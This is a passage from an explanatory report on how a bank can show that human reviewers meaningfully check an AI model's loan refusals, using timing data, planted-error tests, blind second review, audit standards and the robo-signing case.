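| Self-employed | 240 | 900 | 45 (too fast) |
| Self-employed | 240 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| Self-employed | 240 | 1,500 | 1,600 |

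Reviewers A and B both have a median review time of 350 seconds, but A has a response-time effort of 1.0 and B has 0.7, because three of B's ten reviews were too fast. The median is the middle value, so the shortest times can fall almost to zero without changing it. The bank has to look at the shortest review times, because medians alone would make the two reviewers look equally careful.

The separate thresholds also matter, because with a single 30-second threshold the bank would have flagged both of A's quick but adequate reviews and missed B's 45-second review of a self-employed applicant.

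Ten files are too few to judge anyone, and the bank would need at least a few weeks of data. It should also be stricter than test researchers, who often accept a score of 0.90 as a sign of real effort. If the team scores 0.97 over a week's 1,000 refusals, 30 applicants received refusals that nobody had time to consider. Each of them can complain about her own case, and the bank cannot defend it by citing the other 970 reviews.

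### Why a long time proves so little

A very short review time can disprove a claim that someone reviewed a file. If the bank states that B considered three years of accounts, but the log shows she was active for only 45 seconds, the statement is false unless the log is incomplete. The bank should first check whether she opened the file earlier or read the accounts in the archive.

A long review time cannot confirm the claim. B may have spent 1,600 seconds on the last file because the accounts were difficult, or because she was chatting to a colleague and occasionally moving the mouse. A time just above the threshold cannot confirm it either. If A had confirmed an employee's refusal after 61 seconds, the review would have counted as 1 in his score, even though a careful review takes about six minutes. A perfect score means only that no review was impossibly fast. To find out whether reviewers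 paid attention, the bank has to give them files with known errors.

### When time becomes a target

Timing data become less reliable once reviewers know they will be judged by them. If the bank tells reviewers to spend at least 60 seconds on each employee's file, a reviewer can open a file, answer an email and press "confirm" after 61 seconds. He can also open ten files in separate tabs and let the clocks run at the same time.

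The bank can look for signs of this. Suppose 8% of reviews took less than 60 seconds before the announcement and 1% took between 60 and 65. Afterwards, none take less than 60 and 9% take between 60 and 65. The hasty reviewers are probably just waiting before they click, because real reading would have spread their times over several minutes. The bank can also easily find reviews by the same reviewer whose recorded times overlap.

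Disabling the "confirm" button for the first minute would be a mistake. Every review would then last at least a minute, so the bank could no longer tell from review times which reviewers were skipping files.

Timing reviewers can also push them to hurry, as targets for completed files do. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, though the company says the directors have no incentive to deny claims. The bank would do better to treat a very short review time as a reason to reread the file, and to keep review times out of bonuses and rankings.

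### Timing employees under EU law

A French case about warehouse workers is the best guide to how closely an employer may time its staff under the GDPR.

On 27 December 2023, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. The company runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, where workers carry scanners that record each task. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the authority found unlawful. "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" recorded pauses of between one and ten minutes. CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every interruption. It also considered keeping all the data and indicators for 31 days excessive, since real-time data and weekly statistics would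 be enough to manage staff.

Like response-time effort, Stow Machine Gun flags an action that follows too quickly, so the outcome of Amazon's appeal matters to the bank. *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (Reuters, 2024) reported the appeal in March 2024. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, accepted all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million. Enforcement Tracker's *Amazon France Logistique* entry now lists the lower amount.

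According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second indicator helped find storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. The court accepted the idle-time indicator because it covered only pauses of more than ten consecutive minutes, and found that the third indicator concerned only the moments around scheduled breaks. But it upheld CNIL's objection to keeping the indicators for 31 days, because Amazon had not proved that it needed each one for that long.

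A bank in France can now argue with some confidence that it may flag implausibly fast reviews to find mistakes. The ruling gives much less support for timing every pause, and it does not bind courts in other countries. Article 88 of the GDPR also lets member states make their own rules on employees' data. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the bank used AI to evaluate reviewers from their timing data, that tool could be a high-risk system under the AI Act.

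The ruling on the 31 days does not necessarily prevent the bank from keeping review records for years. The court considered whether Amazon needed its indicators to reassign, advise and assess workers, whereas the bank would keep the display and decision times of each case to answer legal claims. Answering legal claims does not justify keeping a history of each reviewer's pauses. The bank should document the two purposes separately and stop managers from using the older records to rate staff.

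It can also collect less data. The software could log activity only within the review screen and the document archive, without using webcams or recording keystrokes, and delete the detailed data within two weeks of calculating the active time. Managers could see weekly team figures, and two auditors could link a time to a name only after a complaint or a sudden rise in fast reviews.

A team score of 0.97 could mean that all five reviewers rushed six files each, or that one reviewer rushed 30 and has a score of 0.85. The workload is probably too high in the first case, while in the second the bank needs to talk to one person. Weekly figures for each reviewer would show which it is, and CNIL considered weekly statistics per employee sufficient for assessment and training. The auditors could first check these figures with code numbers in place of names, and rule out a logging fault before anyone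 learns whose score is low.

Before the bank starts timing reviewers, it must also tell them what it records and why. This includes temporary staff, whom Amazon failed to inform properly until April 2020.

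## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and still miss the mistake in it. To know whether reviewers protect applicants, the bank needs their catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs they override. The bank cannot calculate this rate from its review records, because they show which refusals reviewers overrode but not which others they should have overridden. The bank may be tempted to report its override rate instead, since software can count overrides automatically.

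### What an override rate hides

The override rate depends on the model's error rate *e*, the catch rate *s*, and the false-override rate *f*, which is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override.

Override rate = e·s + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts justified overrides and the second counts unjustified ones. The share of all cases that end in an uncaught error is e·(1 − s). Two teams can have almost the same override rate and very different results:

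| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate (e) | 5% | 3% |
| Catch rate (s) | 60% | 98% |
| False-override rate (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 3.91% |
| Cases with an uncaught error | 2% | 0.06% |

Every week, each team overrides about 39 of 1,000 recommended refusals. Team A leaves 20 applicants a week with an unsound refusal, compared with about one every two weeks for Team B.

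Reviewers can even override more often while reviewing worse. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. If loan reviewers overrode a model's wrong and correct refusals at those rates, and the model was wrong 5% of the time, they would override 11.7% of refusals, three times as many as Team A. About four in five of those overrides would be unjustified, and the reviewers would still miss errors in 2.8% of cases.

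The false-override rate is fairly easy to estimate, because a second officer can reread each week's 39 or so overrides. If she finds about ten unjustified, the reviewers wrongly overrode roughly 1% of the 950 sound refusals. The catch rate is harder to measure, because the missed errors are among some 960 confirmed refusals and look the same in the records as the sound ones.

Even a high catch rate covers only the refusals that reviewers see. If the bank's model also recommended 50 unsound approvals a week that no one reviewed, a team that caught 60% of the 50 unsound refusals would catch only 30% of the model's errors.

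### A test with 40 planted errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to use seeded cases, which are cases with a known error that the bank places in a reviewer's queue without marking them as tests. If the bank plants 40 unsound refusals over eight weeks and reviewers override 31, the measured catch rate is 31 ÷ 40 = 77.5%.

Forty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

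(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.775, *n* is 40 and *z* is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 88%. With 50 unsound refusals a week, reviewers could therefore be missing between 6 and 19 of them.

The bank can also use the result to estimate how often its model is wrong, by rearranging the formula for the override rate:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

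An override rate of 3.95%, a false-override rate of 1% and a catch rate of 77.5% imply a model error rate of about 3.9%. The ends of the catch rate's Wilson interval give error rates of 3.4% and 4.8%. These estimates are valid only if reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

The 40 cases take six hours of reviewers' time at nine minutes each, although preparing a convincing file probably takes longer than reviewing it. The bank should also plant some sound refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who recognises a planted file will know that it contains an error.

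ICO's *Human review*, the UK regulator's audit toolkit, similarly lists "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, as an option for checking that the reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects a written test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Setting the target in advance matters because a manager who has already seen a result of 77.5% can easily decide that 75% is good enough.

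### Choosing realistic errors

The bank could get almost any catch rate by choosing easier or harder errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of altered ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Reviewers in *Bias in the Loop* caught most swapped digits but under a third of errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot.

The bank should therefore plant errors in roughly the proportions in which its model makes them. It can learn some of these proportions from past overrides, but those contain only errors that somebody noticed. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI review tools for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and had the same difficulty, because he could not say how his errors compared with those in real papers. Seven of the errors were missed by every tool, and all seven were omissions, where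 he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers too may find it harder to notice a missing bonus than a wrong salary, so the bank should plant both kinds of error.

A good way to make a seeded case is to start with an old application that the bank approved and the borrower repaid. The tester replaces the identifying details, changes the recorded income from €3,200 to €2,300, leaves the payslips showing the higher figure, and runs the model again. The model then refuses the application because of the wrong income, and the score and explanation on the screen match. If the tester typed in a low score instead, an alert reviewer might notice that the explanation didn't fit it.

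Airport security has a permanent version of this test, called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Some of the planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visual flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these faults. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted threats,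 which may overstate how many real ones they would detect, because the faults make some planted threats easier to spot.

Testers also have to maintain their test cases. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace an image that nearly everyone detects and re-examine one that most people miss, in case it is unrealistically hard. A bank should be careful about removing cases that reviewers miss, because removing all of them would raise its catch rate without anyone reviewing better.

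### Protecting customers and informing staff

A seeded case must not lead to a real letter, payment or credit check. The bank can keep a list of seeded cases that reviewers cannot see, and have the software that sends letters check each decision against it. It should also exclude these cases from its ordinary override statistics and from any retraining data. The phone number listed for the applicant needs to reach a tester, in case a reviewer calls it.

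Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe solved the same problem in a Boston hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They gave each image a fictitious name and patient number and kept the readings out of official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

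All 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. The bank can therefore tell its reviewers that test cases exist, what it does with the results and who sees them, as long as it keeps secret which files are tests. After a test, it should show reviewers the errors they missed as well as those they caught.

An organization should be wary of scoring individual reviewers. If it divides 40 seeded cases equally among the five reviewers, each gets eight, and a reviewer who catches the errors in five has a detection rate with a 95% Wilson interval of 31% to 86%. Evans and colleagues had similarly few cases for each radiologist and treated the whole practice as one observer.

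A test is harder to keep secret when colleagues run it. The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. GAO reports that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and that TSA officials suspected some local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at smaller airports had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. Another reason not to have the bank's lending department run its own tests is that a high catch rate makes the department look good.

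### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A training exercise in which half the files contain errors will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real work, where errors are rarer, because people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

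The effect also appears among professionals. The radiologists in Boston missed 30% of the inserted cancers during their normal work, where about 1% of patients had cancer, including the test cases. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

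If the bank's reviewers behaved similarly, they would miss 15 of 50 unsound refusals a week, but a classroom test would suggest that they miss only six.

A particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. At the bank, 5% of refusals may be unsound, but only one in 1,000 may result from confusing gross and net pay. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

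Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, but does not reliably change their ability to tell a target from a harmless object. This increase in the evidence demanded was no smaller among professionals than among novices. Small studies reported the largest increases, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, ran an experiment with 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

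None of these studies tested people reading loan files, and there is reason to expect a weaker effect there. The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, which mostly taught them that targets were rare. Loan reviewers almost never learn whether a refusal was right. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without feedback even became more willing to choose the rare category. However, most of the low-prevalence tests that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, close to the hypothetical model's error rate. The safest course is to test reviewers in their ordinary queue.

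The bank should also add seeded cases slowly. Adding five to each week's 1,000 refusals raises the share that are unsound from 5% to about 5.5%, whereas adding all 40 in one week would raise it to almost 9%.

### When the test changes the reviewers

Planting errors can itself make people better at finding real ones. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, though it also increased false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). In a later experiment, newly trained airport screeners kept the improvement when threats became rare again (Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*).

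This benefit may be narrow. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added known targets to a task in which students searched for rare letters. The students then found more of the real targets. But when they had to look for both T and O and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. Eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted more often.

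A bank that planted only wrong salaries might therefore train its reviewers to check salaries. Its measured catch rate would then rise even if reviewers still missed undeclared bonuses and outdated debts. The bank should vary the errors and add new kinds from time to time. The first result for each new kind is the most informative because reviewers have not yet learned to expect that kind of error.

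### Blind second review

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle errors that a tester thought of. To see how reviewers handle the model's actual errors, the bank can have a second officer decide a random sample of files again without seeing the first reviewer's decision or reasons. A third person settles any disagreements.

Concealing the first decision matters because hindsight changes what people see. Evans and colleagues note that when radiologists re-examine old mammograms of patients later diagnosed with cancer, they classify 10% to 35% as missed cancers, depending partly on whether they know about the diagnosis.

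Rereading past refusals takes much longer than using seeded cases. If 5% of refusals are unsound, the bank must reread about 800 files to find 40 errors. At nine minutes a file, that takes 120 hours, compared with six for the 40 seeded cases. Rereading only the files that look suspicious would save time, but those files would not represent the queue.

Second reviewers also miss errors. Suppose a week's refusals contain 50 errors, and the first and second reviewers each find 30. If they miss errors independently, both will find about 18 of the same errors. The bank can estimate the first reviewer's catch rate as the share of the second reviewer's finds that the first also found. This gives 18 ÷ 30 = 60%, which is correct. But if both overlook the same difficult errors, they may have 27 finds in common, and the estimate would be 27 ÷ 30 = 90%, although the first reviewer still found only 30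 of 50.

Two officers who took the same course on the same day are likely to share such blind spots. A second reviewer with a different background, such as an accountant for the self-employed applicants, would make the estimate more reliable. Litvak's AI tools illustrate the benefit of varied reviewers, since the best one caught 71 of the 100 errors but together they caught 93.

### Later outcomes, and the loans nobody made

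In some fields, later events show what reviewers missed. When a woman develops breast cancer, radiologists can check her earlier mammograms for signs of it. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* cites studies in which up to half of such cancers had visible signs on earlier images, though some of these signs were minor and looked benign.

A lender sees outcomes only for the loans it made, so they can reveal bad overrides but not the unsound refusals that reviewers confirmed.

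Complaints expose some unsound refusals, but many people never complain. A bank might also check whether refused applicants repaid other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) linked credit reports with data on lenders and applicants to estimate the default risk of people whom lenders had narrowly rejected. An EU bank would need a legal basis under the GDPR to keep collecting data about people it had refused. It could instead lend to a small random group of applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept the losses. The bank would learn the most about refused applicants this way, but few lenders will want to do it for large loans, and it would be irresponsible to lend to people who clearly can't afford the instalments.

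### Whether overrides beat the model

Outcomes are more useful for judging overrides. The bank can compare the default rate on overridden refusals with the rate on loans just above the model's cut-off score, as the validator did for part-time applicants. A simple average across all overrides may mislead because it mixes easy overrides with doubtful ones.

Suppose the bank assigns files at random, and two reviewers each handle 10,000 recommended refusals a year. The strict reviewer approves 200 applicants, of whom eight default (4%), and the lenient one approves 600, of whom 48 default (8%). Their files are alike on average, so if the lenient reviewer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the lenient reviewer's 400 extra approvals led to 40 extra defaults, a default rate of 10%. If 6% of borrowers just above the model's cut-off default, the strict reviewer's approvals defaulted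 less often than the model's weakest approvals, while the lenient reviewer's extra approvals defaulted more often.

Court data have a similar gap, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods to evaluate bail judges' overrides despite this gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

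Court decisions differ from lending decisions, and Chen and colleagues found that loan officers earned more on average than the AI's terms would have. Still, the variation between judges suggests that a team's average may not describe each member. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the outperforming judges in a sample of 62 were much less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. They may have been better at picking out the relevant facts from information the algorithm lacked. At the bank, an officer with a good record could explain to colleagues which documents change her mind.

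A bank can hardly hire such people deliberately. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines how people respond to uncertain model predictions, nobody yet knows how to identify these decision-makers in advance. The bank can only find them by tracking their overrides.

### Whether overrides fall unevenly

Reviewers can make accurate overrides and still treat groups of applicants differently. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk assessment tool, describes evidence from Kentucky that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants. It also gives an example from Virginia in which discretion helped, because judges systematically departed from a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences.

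Lending raises similar concerns. A World Bank blog post on US mortgages reports that lenders were 1.6% less likely to reject minority applicants when the loan officer handling the application was a minority rather than white. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that lenders who override credit scores inconsistently may be discriminating unlawfully.

Override rates can differ between groups even when reviewers treat both fairly. Suppose reviewers override 5% of men's refusals and 3% of women's. If the model's refusals are wrong more often for men, careful reviewers should override more of them. If they are wrong equally often for both groups, the reviewers are either missing more errors about women or wrongly approving more men. The formula for the override rate applies to each group separately, so the bank needs a catch rate and a false-override rate for each.

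Seeded cases can test whether reviewers catch errors equally often in men's and women's files. The tester prepares two versions of each file, identical except for the applicant's name and sex, and randomly assigns them to different reviewers. If the 40 planted errors were 20 such pairs, the 31 catches might consist of 17 in the men's files (85%) and 14 in the women's (70%). A gap of three files could easily arise by chance, as the confidence intervals are 64% to 95% for men and 48% to 85% for women. The bank should repeat the test over several quarters before concluding whether reviewers treat the two groups differently.

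A lender can reduce the risk of reviewer bias before it is certain that the bias exists. Reviewers rarely need an applicant's name, sex or nationality to decide whether a payslip contradicts the recorded income, so the software can hide those details until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

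## Assembling the evidence and judging whether it is enough

Suppose the hypothetical bank has gathered its policies, review records, timing data and test results into one file for others to assess. A judge hearing one applicant's complaint mainly needs to know whether someone considered the decision to refuse her. The bank's internal auditor must judge whether the reviews worked over a whole year, and a supervisor's examiner may ask about both. Financial auditors have long experience of judging this kind of evidence, because companies also rely on managers' statements that they have checked something.

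### How auditors test a review

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2201* covers controls over financial reporting, so it does not bind anyone examining loan refusals, but its tests of design and operating effectiveness suit that work too. An auditor tests design effectiveness by asking whether a control would prevent or detect material errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. The auditor tests operating effectiveness by checking whether people do carry it out that way and have the necessary authority and competence.

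The auditor should check the design of the review before its operation, because she learns little from confirming that reviewers completed every form if they never see the payslips. A review that allows 90 seconds a file fails on design, since no reviewer could read the documents in that time. Allowing nine minutes and supplying every document may be enough to pass on design, but the review still fails in operation if reviewers confirm refusals without reading the files.

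The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce. Inquiry, such as asking a reviewer how she works, is the weakest and is never enough alone. Watching her work is better, though most people take more care when watched. Inspecting the records is better still, and the strongest test is re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control herself.

The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), an alert to auditors, discusses management review controls, in which a manager typically compares the accounts with the figures she expected and investigates large differences. According to the alert, verifying that someone signed off on the review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The auditor also has to find out what information the manager used, how big a difference had to be before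 she investigated it, what she then did and what she concluded.

In the PCAOB's example, the financial controllers of four branches compare their branches' monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year. The auditor repeats some of these comparisons with the same information and checks whether she finds the same differences. At the bank, she would decide some applications again from the documents the reviewer had. Two careful people can disagree about a borderline applicant, so one different decision proves little. But if a reviewer confirmed a refusal even though the payslip showed €900 more than the recorded income, he almost certainly missed the discrepancy.

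Even professional auditors sometimes accept too little evidence. Inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 of them (15%) the audit firm didn't have enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's internal control. One common fault was failing to test management reviews properly.

The PCAOB also warns auditors not to infer that a control works just because they have found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a bank that receives no complaints has not shown that its reviewers are careful. The PCAOB says auditors should not use test results from people who lack objectivity, however competent they are. That would rule out a catch rate measured by a lending manager whose bonus depends on the result.

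### Robo-signing

In 2010, US banks learned the consequences of signing documents without checking them. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to foreclose on a home (take it because the owner had stopped paying). Courts often decided these cases without a trial, relying on affidavits. In these sworn statements, an employee of the mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, confirmed the debt from personal knowledge.

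In autumn 2010, reports alleged that employees of large servicers were signing these statements in bulk without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated five servicers because the government insured many of the mortgages.

The leader of a foreclosure team at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, according to HUD OIG's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). In an eight-hour day, 400 affidavits would have left him 72 seconds for each. He admitted that he routinely signed without reviewing the supporting documents.

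According to HUD OIG's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), Bank of America employees signed 809,000 documents in two years, and the ten busiest signed between 31,000 and 78,000 each. The data were incomplete, so the true totals may be higher. One manager testified that she simply looked for the "Sign Here" sticker, because a vice president had told her that someone had already verified the information. The bank's quality control staff testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

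According to HUD OIG's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews for Five Mortgage Servicers* (2012), most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own name was typed correctly, and some held the title of vice president only so that they could sign. An examiner who reads that a "senior credit officer" reviewed a loan should therefore ask what else that person has the authority to decide. Together, the five servicers used flawed processes for 34,357 insurance claims and received more than $4.1 billion for them.

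The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS examined 14 mortgage servicers and about 2,800 foreclosure files for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They reported that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. Only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had qualified for a trial loan modification. The regulators still issued orders against all 14 servicers for unsafe or unsound practices and violations of law. A bank that neglects its reviews therefore cannot assume that regulators will excuse it because its model is usually right.

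The regulators also criticised the servicers for lacking audit trails that linked the amounts in the affidavits to internal records. The servicers' few internal audits had missed the fundamental faults.

In February 2012, the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest servicers, with $20 billion in relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash (HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012)). The total was not for robo-signing alone, because the settlement also covered other abuses, such as deceptive offers to modify loans. It required signers to review the evidence themselves. An independent monitor could impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for certain repeat violations.

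Finding out which borrowers the servicers had harmed was very difficult. The regulators' orders eventually covered 16 servicers and required them to hire consultants to search their foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 for errors. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) says that complexity, overly broad guidance and limited monitoring hampered this work. In 2013 the regulators ended it at 15 of the servicers. Those servicers instead had to pay $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of just under $900 each, and provide $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures.

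GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) found that the regulators themselves were checking the servicers' policies on preventing foreclosures without testing whether staff followed them.

### Testing 59 records

The bank's model recommends about 52,000 refusals a year, far too many for an examiner to read. If she picks 59 review records at random and all of them are adequate, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the reviews lack adequate records.

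If exactly 5% of the records were inadequate, each one she drew would have a 95% chance of passing. The chance that all 59 would pass is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If more than 5% were inadequate, the chance would be even smaller, so a bank with too many bad records would pass less than one time in 20. With 58 records the chance would be 5.1%, which is just too high. A stricter limit of 2% would require 149 clean records, and a limit of 1% would require 299.

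The examiner has to define "adequate" before she draws the sample. She might require the record to show the model's output, the documents the reviewer opened, a reason that fits the file, and a decision made before the letter went out. She should also draw the sample from the list of refusal letters, because the list of review records leaves out any refusal that nobody reviewed.

Suppose 58 records pass and one fails because the reviewer gave no reason. The bank has not met the standard, and the examiner can't replace the failed record with another. One failure in 59 is compatible with up to about 7.8% of records being inadequate. The failure does not prove the review process is ineffective, since the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. The examiner has to find out why the record failed.

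If the reviewer forgot to write a reason, the examiner can check more of his records. If the software lost every reason entered over three days in March, about 600 refusals have the same fault, and she can identify them without sampling. The bank should then have someone reconsider the affected applications, mark the new reviews with their real dates, and correct the software. The examiner can then test a fresh sample from the following months.

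A sample of 93 records with one failure meets the 95% standard only if the examiner chose 93 at the start. If she first gives the bank a chance to pass with 59, and after one failure draws another 34 and passes the bank if those are clean, a bank with 5% bad records will pass about 7.5% of the time.

A good bank also has a high chance of failing the test. If only 1% of a bank's records are inadequate, a sample of 59 will contain at least one of them 45% of the time. Planning for a sample of 93 and allowing one inadequate record reduces that bank's risk of failing the test to 24%.

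An examiner may want an estimate of the error rate rather than a pass-or-fail result. HUD OIG randomly selected 118 of 32,699 Bank of America claims, aiming for a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points at 90% confidence. The files showed that the bank had not consistently kept the legal documents supporting its foreclosures.

A clean sample proves less about small groups. If one applicant in five is self-employed, only about 12 of the 59 records will concern self-employed applicants. Twelve clean records are compatible with up to 22% of that group's records being inadequate, so an examiner who is worried about the group should sample it separately. A complete record can still describe a poor decision.

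### Evidence from weak to strong

The seven kinds of evidence below are listed from weakest to strongest for judging the review process as a whole, but each can still hide a problem.

1. **Policy.** It shows what management told reviewers to do, but it may be newer than the reviews. Bank of America gave investigators only policies that had mostly taken effect between May and October 2010, at the end of the two years under investigation.
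2. **Training record.** It shows that a reviewer attended a course, but not what she learned or whether she took it in time. Wells Fargo began training its notaries, who certify signatures, only after the inspector general's review had started.
3. **Signature.** It connects a named person to a particular case. As the robo-signing affair showed, that person may not have read anything.
4. **Timed record.** It can expose an impossibly short review, such as the 1.2-second average reported at Cigna. A longer time does not prove that the reviewer was paying attention.
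5. **Reasoned record.** A reason that cites a fact from the file suggests that someone read it, unless software wrote the reason. A reviewer can also cite the right payslip and overlook the missing bonus.
6. **Override that changed an outcome.** It shows that a reviewer had the power to disagree and used it. She may have done so as a favour to an applicant she knew, or have missed a dozen errors the same day.
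7. **Measured catch rate.** Only this measures the errors that reviewers miss. It may be too high because the planted errors were easy or a colleague warned the reviewers, and it may be out of date if the workload has since doubled.

The ranking of the evidence changes if the question concerns one applicant. A 90% catch rate does not prove that anyone opened her file, so the record of the reviewer's reasoning in her case is better evidence.

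Evidence is also stronger when its parts come from different sources. If a reviewer writes that he telephoned an applicant, the examiner can confirm the call in the phone system's log. If the reviewer writes the reason for a decision, selects the documents for the audit file and reports his own working time, the examiner has only his word for all three.

### What each rule needs

In the table, "direct" evidence addresses something central to the rule, and "supporting" evidence helps only in combination with other evidence.

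| Evidence | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Effective challenge, SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that sets out roles and powers | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |
| Reviewers' training and authority | Direct | Direct | None |
| Signature with times | Supporting | Supporting | None |
| Reasoned record of each review | Direct | Supporting | Supporting, once experts analyse the reasons |
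| Overrides that changed outcomes | Direct | Direct | Supporting, once experts analyse them |
| Measured catch rate | Supporting | Direct | Supporting, as a way to estimate the model's error rate |
| Proof that a review came before each refusal letter | Direct | None | None |
| Test of the stop function | None | Direct | None |
| Validator's finding, developer's reply and retest | None | Supporting | Direct |

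Policies, overrides, catch rates and records of reviewers' reasons can serve as evidence under all three rules. A bank with a limited budget should probably improve those records first. They are direct evidence for Article 22 of the GDPR, the only one of the three rules that already binds the bank, and experts can later use the recorded reasons to challenge the model.

Proof that the review came before the letter serves only Article 22 of the GDPR, and the test of the stop function serves only the AI Act. The Federal Reserve expects effective challenge from independent experts who can get the model changed, so the bank can't satisfy the US guidance by having more loan officers sign more refusals.

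### Two files for the same loan process

Suppose two EU lenders, Alder and Birch, use similar models. Each refuses about 1,000 applicants a week and employs five reviewers.

Alder's file opens with a 60-page policy that the board approved. The policy gives reviewers full authority to override, requires them to read every document and names a substitute for everyone who can stop the model. All five reviewers passed a two-day course. For each refusal, Alder has a record with a name, a date and the word "approved".

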